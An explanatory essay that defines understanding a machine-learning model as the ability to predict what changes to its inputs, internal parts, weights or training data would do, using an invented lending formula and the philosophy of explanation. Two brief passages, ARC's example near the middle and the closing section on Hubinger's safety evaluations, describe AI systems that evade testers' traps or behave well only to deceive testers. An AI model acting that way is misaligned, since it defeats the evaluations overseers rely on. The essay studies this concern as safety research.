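# Understanding a machine-learning model by predicting what changes to it would do

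## What a trained model is and which changes to it can be asked about

Researchers do not agree on what it means to understand a machine-learning model. One proposed test is whether a person can predict how the model's behaviour would change if its inputs, internal parts, weights or training data were different.

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. It turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a decision or a label, by doing arithmetic with numbers called weights. During training, a procedure compares the model's outputs on a set of examples with the outputs its developers want, and adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, to bring the two closer. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone who has them can compute the model's output for any input.

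An invented lender's model is small enough to write out in full:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 1

The weights are 0.04 for income in thousands, −0.5 for each missed payment, and a constant −1. They would have come from records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. The lender approves any application that scores zero or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3, so the lender refuses.

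A neural network consists of many sums like this one. Each internal unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple rule to the total, commonly replacing anything below zero with zero. A unit's activation is the value it takes while the network processes one input, and the activations of one layer of units are the inputs to the next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, and some have trillions.

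Complete access to such a network brings surprisingly little insight into how it works. Its developers can read every weight, compute every activation and rerun the network as often as they like. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines fully. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of no one, themselves included, who could say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and elementary operations. They looked for understanding in the training recipe instead. Six years later, the AI company Anthropic still introduced its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

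That is now a little too strong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers can understand most single neurons even in models with trillions of weights, and saw this as a reason for optimism about understanding whole networks. But knowing what makes one neuron active does not yet explain how millions of them together produce an answer. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 essay that defends the goal of full understanding, concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures its author could think of. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms inside networks, had shifted much of its effort to work likely to help with safety within about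 18 months.

We need some idea of what understanding a model would look like to judge how close anyone has come to it. Under the counterfactual criterion, understanding a model means being able to answer what-if questions about it correctly. A what-if question asks what would have happened if some factor had been different, and a counterfactual change is that hypothetical difference, which nobody actually made. The criterion comes from the work of philosophers who tie explanation to knowing how things would otherwise have gone. Much of its appeal for machine learning is practical, because what-if questions about a model usually have right answers that someone can check.

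### Four kinds of change

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort methods for explaining a model's output by whether they trace it to features of the input, internal components, or training data. Separate research communities developed around each, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they share most of their techniques. The simplest is to change something and measure how much the output changes. Answering what-if questions also requires a fourth category, changes to the weights, because an edited weight affects every later input, while a change to an internal component can last for only a single run.

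Here is what changes of each kind do to the applicant whom the lender refused.

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3 | Refused |
| Input: income of 37.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 0 | Approved |
| Input: no missed payment | 1.2 − 0 − 1 = 0.2 | Approved |
| Internal part: missed-payment term overwritten with 0 in this run | 1.2 − 0 − 1 = 0.2 | Approved |
| Weights: penalty for a missed payment halved to 0.25 | 1.2 − 0.25 − 1 = −0.05 | Refused |
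| Training data: one past borrower left out | Depends on refitting | Unknown |

A change to the input does not alter the model itself. For photographs, a standard change is to cover part of the picture with a grey square and see how the prediction shifts.

To change an internal part, someone runs the model on the original input and overwrites a value partway through. In the lender's model, that value could be the missed-payment term, which is −0.5 for this applicant. This is called an intervention, which means setting one part of a system to a chosen value from outside while the rest works as before. Ablation means switching off or overwriting an internal part to see what changes. The replacement value can be zero or something else. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition on locating the parts of language models that matter for a given behaviour,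 the evaluations set components to the values they would take on a different, counterfactual input. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the example of a language model that normally continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The experimenters take activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of", put them into the corresponding place in the Paris run, and check whether the most likely next word changes, for instance to "Italy".

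In the table, overwriting the missed-payment term has the same effect as removing the missed payment from the application, because missed payments enter the lender's formula in just one place. In a network, an input feature usually feeds many units, so overwriting one of those units can give quite different results from changing the input.

A change to the weights applies to every applicant. Halving the penalty is not enough to get this applicant the loan, since the penalty would have to fall to 0.2. But it raises the score of an applicant with an income of 35 and one missed payment from −0.1 to 0.15, and that applicant gets the loan. The usual way to change the weights of a large network is fine-tuning, which means training it further. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned language model with the same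 neuron in the original to find which ones were responsible for the newly trained behaviour.

The last row of the table has no number in it, and no amount of staring at the formula will supply one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make the reason visible by writing a model's output as

Y = Model(X; θ(X^tr))

where X is the input, θ stands for the weights and X^tr is the training data. The data affect the output only through the weights, and the lender's weights do not record which borrowers produced them. To find out what the decision would have been without a particular borrower, the lender has to go back to the old records, remove that borrower and fit the formula again. Statisticians call this leave-one-out. It is cheap for a formula with three weights. For a neural network, doing it for every training example means one full training run per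 example plus the original, which Mucsányi and colleagues call infeasible in real-life settings.

One can also keep every training example but change its label, the answer that the training data attach to it. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) examines whether a network's prediction about a person would have been different if some biased labels in the training data had been different. An exact formula for that effect can't be derived for the usual training procedure, so the method uses two approximations, one for how the labels affect training and one for how closely training examples resemble the case being predicted.

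### Predicting a change and running it

Running a changed model means making the change and computing the output. A computer can do that with no insight into anything. Predicting means saying what the output would be before anyone has made the change. The counterfactual criterion is about predicting, and running provides the answers against which to mark the predictions. The capital-cities experiment keeps the two apart. The experimenters first swapped activations and recorded whether the most likely word changed. They then trained language models as predictors to say whether it had, on a set of cases split evenly between changed and unchanged, so that blind guessing would be right half the time. (A predictor is the person or program that tries to say what the model would do after a change.)

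*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains language models to predict their own behaviour under changed conditions, but acknowledges that such predictions aren't needed when "one could just run the counterfactual". It uses them as a controlled way to measure how much a model has learned about itself. It considers open-ended explanations more useful, since they may mention a cause that the reader had not thought of and so would not have tested.

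The objection also fails when running the experiment is impractical or wouldn't settle the question. Retraining a large network thousands of times takes too much computation, and some questions cover more situations than anyone could try. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, gives the example of whether there are unusual situations in which a highly intelligent system would undermine human control. Trying the system on a huge number of inputs may not settle this, because such a system may not fall for the traps its testers set. ARC would therefore like to work out facts about a network's behaviour from its weights. In 2026 it opened a contest on a much easier problem of the same type, in which contestants use a limited amount of computation to estimate the average output of a network with random weights and eight hidden layers of 256 units. They are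 allowed to run the network on many inputs and take the average, though ARC expects the best methods to avoid this altogether.

Predicting a very small model is nearly the same as running it. A loan officer who works out the −0.3 on paper is, in effect, doing both. Nobody can do that for a network with billions of weights, so a human predictor needs a shorter way to reach the answer.

### Why inspection fails for large networks

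Questions about the lender's formula are easy to answer because each weight has one fixed effect. Another thousand of income adds 0.04 to the score, whatever else is on the application. The formula also has few terms, and everyone knows what income and a missed payment are. Mucsányi and colleagues give similar reasons for classing short linear formulas as models that need no separate explanation, but they add that people could not understand even a linear formula if it had millions of features.

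A network has millions of weights, and their effects are not fixed either. Suppose the lender forgave the first missed payment by replacing "missed payments" in the formula with "missed payments minus one, or zero if that is negative". The refused applicant would now score 0.2. Halving or doubling the penalty would not change that score, but it would still considerably change the score of someone with three missed payments. The effect of the weight would now depend on who is applying. Units with a cut-off at zero behave in the same way, and a network stacks them in layers, so whether a unit is active depends on the units before it, and through them on the whole input.

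As long as the same units stay active, such a network behaves like a linear formula of the lender's type. In principle, one could write down the formula for each region of inputs and read off the answers. This works for the smallest network that ARC describes in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny models released in January 2026. The network has 10 weights and has to find the second-largest number in a list of two. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, checked each one, and deduced from the weights an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 weights, the researchers had to exploit approximate symmetries to reduce the work. This is the largest model they claim to understand more or less fully. They could not reach a similar understanding of a network with 432 weights,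 which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time.

ARC wants an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights, that is at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. People can learn a good deal about the 432-weight network without meeting this demanding standard. ARC's own researchers worked out what several of its 16 hidden units compute. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a reader gave a formula that closely fits four of the units and called it far from a complete explanation. Another reader found that setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100%. This correctly answers a what-if question, but the reader got the answer by making the change and running the network. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026)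 still described models of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". A language model with a billion weights is more than two million times as large.

A mathematical result suggests that at least one kind of question about networks is hard in itself, not just because nobody has yet found the right way to read them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem of finding the smallest number of yes-or-no inputs one must flip to reverse a model's decision. This is easy for a linear rule like the lender's, which approves at a score of zero or above. Each flip moves the score by a fixed amount, so one makes the most helpful flips first and stops when the score crosses the line. For networks with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of flips takes one run, but no known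 method finds the smallest set in every case without a search that can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With a hundred inputs, for example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten to flip.

The result concerns the worst case, and the networks people actually train may be easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of how understandable a model is, and they do not always find the simple model easier to analyse. One example is a half-completed application with many yes-or-no boxes still blank. By their analysis, counting the ways to fill them in that would lead to approval is in the same class of very hard counting problems for a linear rule as for a neural network.

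## Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

The counterfactual criterion grew out of a dispute over what makes an explanation good. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and a description of the circumstances. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, accepted that many good explanations contain such a deduction but thought their value came from something else.

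His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists can deduce its strength from Coulomb's law:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The deduction shows that the field must have the strength it has, and that it would be half as strong at twice the distance. The same method gives the field of a wire bent into a circle or wound into a coil, and shows that replacing a copper wire with an iron one wouldn't change the field. Woodward held that an explanation succeeds if and only if it answers a range of what-if questions like these. Deduction alone isn't enough. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so one can deduce that a particular man who takes them won't, but the pills don't explain this because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

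A formula can explain an outcome without being a law of nature. For example, a rough formula for how tall a plant will grow with given amounts of water and fertiliser can explain its height, even if the formula fails for other plants or for extreme amounts. This helps the account apply to machine learning, since a lender's scoring formula isn't a law of nature either.

What-if questions need careful handling, though. When atmospheric pressure falls, the needle of a barometer drops and a storm follows. It sounds true that if the needle had not dropped, there would have been no storm, yet the needle does not explain the storm. Woodward's solution was to count only what would happen under an intervention. To find out whether X makes a difference to Y, someone must change X in such a way that

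- the change in X comes entirely from the intervention,
- the intervention affects Y, if at all, only through X, and leaves the workings of Y's other causes alone, and
- the intervention does not happen to go along with any of Y's other causes.

Turning the needle by hand meets these conditions, and the storm arrives regardless. A natural process could meet them too, so the definition of an intervention does not depend on what people can do. The definition uses the notion of a cause, and Woodward did not offer it as a way to define causation without relying on causal notions. But one can check that a change to the needle is an intervention without already knowing whether needles affect storms.

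Correlations inside a model can mislead in the same way. Suppose that the lender's software puts a red stamp on the file of every applicant who scores below zero. In the records, every refused applicant has a stamp and no approved applicant does, but removing a stamp would not change the decision. A unit in a network can likewise track a decision closely without affecting it. To find out whether it has an effect, we can overwrite the unit and see whether the decision changes.

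### From explanation to understanding

Woodward was writing about explanations, whereas Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, treat understanding itself as the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. In their view, knowing many true statements about something is not enough if one can't use them. Someone who understands the lender's model can say whether the refused applicant would have got the loan with no missed payment, what will happen if the lender halves the penalty, and how much the applicant's income would have to rise for approval.

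Understanding then comes in degrees, growing with the number and precision of the correct inferences a person can draw. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski add that some inferences count for more because they matter more in theory or in practice. They also hold that what-if questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another. For example, "Why did the lender refuse rather than approve?" and "Why was the score −0.3 rather than −0.8?" are different questions about the same applicant. The score was −0.3 rather than −0.8 because the applicant missed one payment and not two, but income could equally well help explain the refusal.

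Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, described three ways people can show that they are able to answer what-if questions about a thing. They can control or repair it, anticipate what it will do, or explain it to others. He warned against equating prediction with understanding, because prediction is only one sign of it. In science he wanted the explanation as well, because someone can have a feel for how a thing behaves without being able to state the principles.

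Kuorikoski and Ylikoski allow people to work out their answers in their heads, on paper or with a computer. Their main example is a simulation based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work, in which two kinds of agents live on a checkerboard and move when too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. Even if agents move only when their own kind makes up less than a third of their neighbourhood, the board usually ends up highly segregated. Hardly anyone could work this out unaided, so Kuorikoski and Ylikoski attribute the understanding to the researcher and the simulation together.

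This is a problem for machine-learning models, because anyone with access can run them. A clerk with the lender's software could answer every question about changed applications without knowing anything about how the software scores them. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski partly answer this by separating understanding a model from understanding the world with it. They say that someone who understands a model knows how its results shift when its assumptions change, and can adapt it to new situations and judge which parts matter most. The clerk can't do most of this. But it remains unclear how much of the work a computer may do before the person no longer counts as understanding anything.

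In 2005 the Dutch philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test that is stricter on this point. Under it, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. The clerk fails this test, but a loan officer passes if she sees at once that a good income can make up for a missed payment. The test also suits large networks, whose outputs nobody can calculate by hand.

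De Regt argues that intelligibility depends on the time and the discipline. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers could only make sense of forces that act by contact, but after Newton's success, those in the eighteenth century took action at a distance as a model of intelligibility. If he is right, the accounts of a neural network that researchers find intelligible may also change as they get used to new concepts.

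### Why the feeling of understanding does not count

Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can be just as satisfying as a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a turning point came when de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Philosophers could then study understanding without relying on anyone's sense of having understood.

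There is good experimental evidence that people can think they understand something better than they do. Ylikoski describes studies in which psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew how various devices work. The participants then explained the devices in detail, answered questions that experts considered central, and read an expert's explanation. After each step they rated their original knowledge again, and the ratings fell sharply. Many were shocked at how little they had known. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so the effect was not just general overconfidence.

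Keil suggested several causes. One is that people looking at a device can infer much of how it works from the visible parts, and then mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory. Another is that learning what a part is for gives people a sudden feeling of insight, which they mistake for understanding how the part works in detail. Both seem likely to affect people who look at a neat diagram of a neural network, although the experiments did not test this.

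Kuorikoski and Ylikoski proposed testing any tool meant to provide understanding by comparing the correct what-if inferences people can draw with and without it. In machine-learning research, the gain in a predictor's accuracy from using such a tool is called uplift. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also proposed checking whether the tool gives people false beliefs about their own ability, which could happen even if it makes them somewhat more accurate.

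### Differences in what-if ability

Two people may each be able to answer some questions about the lender's model, but one may understand it much better than the other. The lender's formula requires an income of at least 25 plus 12.5 for each missed payment. Here are five things a loan officer might know.

| The officer's rule | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Income helps and missed payments hurt | The direction of every change | Whether a change is large enough to matter |
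| With one missed payment, the applicant needs 37.5 | Every applicant with one missed payment | All other applicants |
| The applicant needs 25, plus 12 per missed payment | Most applicants | An income of 37.2 with one missed payment, for example |
| The applicant needs 25, plus 12.5 per missed payment | Every applicant | Changed weights |
| The applicant needs (1 + penalty × missed payments) ÷ income weight | Every applicant, and changes to the penalty or the income weight | Changed training data |

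The rule about direction has a wide range but little precision. The rule for one missed payment is exact but narrow. The rule with 12 in it covers everyone and gives exact figures, but they are slightly inaccurate. The last two rules differ in robustness, which is how well a rule holds when background conditions change. If the lender halves the penalty to 0.25, an officer with the fourth rule will still demand 37.5 from applicants with one missed payment, while an officer with the last rule will work out the new figure of 31.25.

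Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, considered this last kind of improvement perhaps the most fundamental way one explanation can be deeper than another. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also cover a fall on Mars. The officer's last rule likewise includes the penalty as a variable. To go deeper still, the officer would need to know how the weights depend on the records of past borrowers.

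Hitchcock and Woodward wanted an explanation to cover other states the same system could be in, and did not think covering many other systems was a substitute. An officer may therefore learn less about this lender's model from a rule that holds for most lenders in the country than from one that holds for all of this lender's possible applicants. Hitchcock and Woodward also required a rule to hold for all values close to the actual one. A wildly oscillating formula could be right at incomes of 30, 40 and 50 but wrong nearly everywhere in between, which they compared to a stopped watch that is right twice a day. A predictor that does well on a few scattered test cases might also fail on most of the cases between them.

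Improving understanding on one dimension can worsen it on another. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that scientists can usually gain robustness only by giving up some precision. They also list cognitive salience, which is how easily and reliably people can draw the inferences. The last rule in the table is the most robust, but an officer with a queue of applicants may make fewer mistakes with the rule above it. So there is no single scale for ranking people's understanding of a model, and any test score will depend on which questions the testers chose.

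### The argument for applying the account to models

None of this was written with trained networks in mind. The step from scientific understanding to the counterfactual criterion for models goes roughly like this:

1. To understand something is to be able to draw correct what-if inferences about it.
2. A what-if inference is correct if it matches what would happen under an intervention.
3. One can intervene on a trained model by changing its input, an internal part, its weights or its training data, while the rest works as before.
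4. Therefore, to understand a trained model is to be able to say correctly what it would do after such changes.

Most of the philosophical disagreement concerns the opening premise. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski support it by pointing out that people judge each other's understanding by performance, not by trying to look inside each other's minds. This shows that performance is good evidence of understanding, but not quite that understanding consists in performance, and critics have described correct answers that seem to involve no understanding. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would reply that we call someone's mental picture of a thing correct only because of what the person can do with it.

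The premise about correctness works very well for inputs, since running the model gives the answer. It needs some care with training data because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights. The same change to the data can therefore lead to different models, so a what-if question about the data has a definite answer only if the random choices stay fixed or the question is about the average over many training runs.

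The claim that one can intervene on a model has drawn a serious philosophical objection, even though it looks like the safest claim of all. It seems safe because a developer can rerun a network with one number changed, while an economist can't rerun a recession with a different interest rate.

### Whether a model has causes to intervene on

Woodward assumed in 1997 that all explanation is causal, in a suitably broad sense. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that a machine-learning model has no causes in it because it is a mathematical function. When someone squares 2 to get 4, the 2 does not cause the 4. The computer that runs the model does have causal processes in it, as electrical charges move through its chips, but people who ask why a model classified a scan as cancerous are not asking about the chips. The same model could run on different hardware, and if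 a faulty chip gave another answer, we would say that the computer had made a mistake, not that the model was different.

Buijsman still applies the interventionist account here. He takes a later, four-part version of Woodward's definition, removes the word "cause", and asks how much of it a model can still satisfy. One can set an input or internal part to a new value, which then no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. The change reaches the output only through the function, just as a change to the training data reaches the function only through the training procedure. One can also make the change without altering anything else. This leaves a non-causal form of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* likewise states that interventionists can accept that there are non-causal explanations.

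A harder problem for him is direction. We explain the lender's refusal by the applicant's income and missed payments, and would never explain the income by the refusal. Causes run one way, but equations don't. The lender's formula can be turned round:

income = (score + 0.5 × missed payments + 1) / 0.04

It is then just as true that if the score had been 0, the income would have been 37.5. Some philosophers answer that many inputs could produce the same output, so the backward question has no unique answer. Buijsman points out that this reply fails for machine learning, because developers have tools that calculate the closest input that would give a desired output.

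His own solution is that software has a built-in order. The data must be there before training starts, and the input before the output. Overwriting the lender's score with 0 during a run, for example, does not raise anyone's income. This seems right, but he admits that the order may rest on causal relations in the machines that run the software, so his solution may still depend on causation. It also doesn't work for every explanation. If two groups repay at different rates, for instance, an imperfect model mathematically cannot satisfy certain definitions of fairness all at once. This fact explains why developers keep running into trade-offs, but it doesn't involve any order of steps.

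The counterfactual criterion depends little on whether Buijsman is right about the metaphysics. As long as the hardware and code work properly, what-if questions have the same answers for the abstract function and the computer. The argument requires only the weaker claim that outputs depend on things one can change separately.

### From "explainable" to "understandable" AI

Researchers who try to make models less opaque usually call their field explainable AI, or XAI. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez argues that they should aim for understanding rather than explanation. Philosophers generally require explanations to be true, but XAI methods mostly provide simplified approximations. Users also differ in what they know and need. A parole officer, for example, will never learn what a computer scientist knows. Whether people trust a model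 also depends on their goals and the risks they face, not just on having an explanation.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez also proposes that understanding a model means being able to use what one knows about it successfully. This could mean answering what-if questions, or fixing the model, improving it, profiting from it or gaming it. He thinks surrogate models are a particularly good way to gain this understanding. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates a complicated one. It can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then be as complicated as the original.

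A surrogate for the lender's model might be the rule "Approve anyone with an income of at least 37.5, and anyone with an income of at least 25 and no missed payments." The rule is correct for everyone with at most one missed payment. It wrongly approves an applicant with an income of 40 and two missed payments, who scores −0.4. Páez would call the rule true enough if it serves the user's purpose. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say it gives understanding of exactly the cases where its answers are correct.

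They disagree about truth. Páez objects that many counterfactual statements are impossible to verify, so it makes little sense to require that they be true. This objection is reasonable for history or economics but weak for trained models, because anyone with access can change an input and see the result. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights a deep network is using, since many settings of the weights would perform equally well, but the developers have the weights on file. His stronger point is that even an accurate list of the weights would not bring understanding.

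Páez also does not think that every correct what-if statement brings understanding. Counterfactual explanations, which Baron lists among the strategies for making opaque models understood, state a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. An applicant who is told "With an income of 37.5, you would have got the loan" learns how to change the outcome but, in Páez's view, not why it would change. The criterion easily allows for this objection, since one correct answer amounts to very little understanding.

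### Rival accounts

De Regt rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that to understand why something happened is simply to know its cause. His example, which Páez quotes, is a student who can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no idea how. If knowing the cause were enough, she would understand why the planet is warming. By the counterfactual criterion she understands a little, because she can say what would happen if there were less carbon dioxide but can answer few other what-if questions.

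Stephen Grimm holds a more demanding version of the view that understanding is knowledge of causes. He thinks that to understand a thing, one must grasp how its elements depend on one another, as someone who understands the New York subway does. His view is close to the counterfactual criterion, and he would probably not be satisfied with the student either, but it differs from that criterion on luck. A loan officer who learns the lender's formula from a forged memo, whose author happened to guess it correctly, can answer every what-if question and so meets that criterion. But philosophers usually hold that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, and Grimm has argued that this kind of luck rules out understanding too. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski concede that it is logically possible for a model built on unsound principles to reliably give correct answers by accident, but they know of no real case.

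Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2019 that understanding is a kind of compression. A person understands something better the more useful information they can generate about it from a short, accurate representation. An officer who knows the lender's formula and one who has memorised the decision for every possible application give identical answers about changed applications. They are therefore equal on those questions by the counterfactual criterion, but Wilkenfeld would rank the officer with the formula higher. The two views may also disagree about "when the needle drops, a storm follows", which summarises the weather records very well and is useful to a sailor, but gives the wrong answer about turning the needle by hand.

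Michael Strevens holds that scientific understanding requires explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his book *Depth* says that one understands an event by recognising how it follows from its causes, in a deduction whose steps mirror the way the causes produced it. On this view, someone who reliably answered what-if questions correctly without seeing how events follow from their causes would not understand them. Strevens also uses a different test for which causes matter. He takes a deduction of the event and removes everything the deduction does not need, and the causes that remain are the ones that made a difference.

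The two tests disagree when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, and the applicant with the score of −0.3 was bankrupt last year. The lender would still have refused without the missed payment, so asking only about that payment suggests it was irrelevant. Strevens would count it as relevant, because the deduction that uses the score fails without it. Woodward deliberately set such cases aside in 1997. A defender of the counterfactual criterion can ask what would have happened with neither the missed payment nor the bankruptcy, and someone who understands the lender's rules will know that the applicant would have got the loan.

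## Whether correct prediction is enough for understanding, or needed for it

Under the counterfactual criterion, a person understands a model if and only if they can correctly answer what-if questions about it. Critics have objected with cases of people who answer well but seem to understand nothing, and of people who understand a system but can't say what it will do. A defender can usually deal with such a case by changing the test, though each change has a drawback.

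### Correct answers without understanding

The clerk predicts every decision correctly by typing each changed application into the lender's software and reading off the result. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, imagined a similar but much more elaborate tool, a simulation of a brain circuit that includes the ion channels of single neurons. If running it were the only way to predict behaviour, they thought, we would hesitate to say that we understood how the brain produces behaviour. They preferred a test that, like de Regt and Dieks's, rules out exact calculation, and they credited it to the physicist Richard Feynman.

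Biologists now have simulations of whole bacteria that track individual types of molecule through a complete cell cycle. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) value these simulations for combining data and for testing genetic changes that would be hard to make in a laboratory. But they doubt that running the simulations has yet produced new understanding. They don't think this is inevitable, and attribute it to how few people have studied why the simulated cells behave as they do.

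Limiting the predictor's resources, for example by forbidding her to run the model, would exclude the clerk, but it would also exclude a loan officer who works out a score on paper, and it would be odd to conclude that he doesn't understand the formula. A limit on computing time avoids this problem but makes understanding depend on equipment, since a clerk who failed last year could pass this year if the lender bought faster computers.

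Now suppose the clerk has no software, only a table of past answers. If incomes run from 0 to 200 in whole thousands and missed payments from 0 to 10, a complete table has 2,211 rows. She can look up any of these cases, but she can't answer questions about an income of 37.5 or a halved penalty. A second repair is therefore to ask about a wide range of changes. She could in principle make a bigger table, but a network with a hundred yes-or-no inputs would need about 10³⁰ rows, even without changes to its weights. Testers then have to decide how wide the range should be, because an officer who knows everything about realistic applications shouldn't lose marks over applicants with an income of ten billion.

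The table also does badly if understanding is compression, as Wilkenfeld proposed. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes this precise with a measure from information theory. His main subject is whether networks understand the world, but he means the account to cover people as well. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and L(D) is the number needed to list the data outright. At one bit per decision, the clerk's 2,211 decisions take 2,211 bits. The lender's formula fits into a dozen typed characters, or about a hundred bits, and leaves nothing to fill in. The table saves nothing at all, so Freeborn would call it memorisation.

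He illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had excellent records of where Mars had been and could interpolate between them. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force. But Freeborn does not think compression is enough. An image classifier can compress its training photographs by relying on backgrounds that happen to match the right labels, and then fail on photographs taken elsewhere.

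Compactness may also be too strict a requirement. Lillicrap and Kording, who consider it necessary for understanding, compared two board games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go perfectly, and a player who learns any handful of rules still has much to learn. They expected networks that recognise objects to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that follow from no general principle. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks that sort photographs into about a thousand categories to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the compressed versions.

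Physicists can describe a gas compactly by its temperature and pressure, without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that brains allow anything similar, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The weights of a trained network likewise carry traces of its training data. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, no one will pass a test that requires a compact description of the networks people most want to understand. That result could be correct, but the test would then be unable to distinguish better understanding from worse.

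A second network trained to predict the first is harder to rule out than a table, because it can be right about inputs that nobody has recorded. Neuroscientists already have such predictors for real neurons. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes networks trained on 25 minutes of moving images to predict how cells in the retina respond. Older, hand-built models did well with dots and bars of light but badly with natural scenes. The networks can predict responses to natural scenes, and even one trained only on visual noise did so fairly well. But the relation they have learned between image and response is encoded in their weights, and their builders can't state it. De Regt and Dieks called a perfect predictor of this kind an oracle and argued that it would not count as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how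 it arrived at its predictions.

A predictor can match a system's outputs without working the way the system does. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a network that learned to predict the movements of planets from simulated orbits but did not uncover the laws behind them. Gelens and colleagues compare two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos, one with five variables and 13 free parameters and the other with two variables and three free parameters. Both produce much the same oscillations. In the larger model, many different rates of making and breaking down a key protein fit a cycle of about 40 minutes, because changes elsewhere in the model can compensate. Getting the length of the cycle right is therefore weak evidence that those rates are right.

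This suggests asking about internal parts. Training a network only on another's inputs and outputs gives it no information about what would happen if someone overwrote one of the other's hidden units. But researchers can train predictors on that too, as they did in the capital-cities experiment, so these questions exclude an oracle only until someone trains one to answer them. They can also be the wrong questions. An applicant who knows exactly how income and missed payments affect the decision seems to understand it well enough without knowing which unit does what. And He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the study of brains with that of artificial networks, warn that different mechanisms can perform the same function, so findings about the parts of one network may not hold for the next.

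### Prediction as a safety test

The same problems become practical if a government lets companies release powerful models based on correct predictions. Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, worried about models that behave well only to deceive their testers. Testing the behaviour of such a model means competing with a capable adversary. He wanted to test instead whether developers understood what sort of model their training had produced and why. Nobody knew how to test this, but one option he considered was having developers predict the model's behaviour in new situations.

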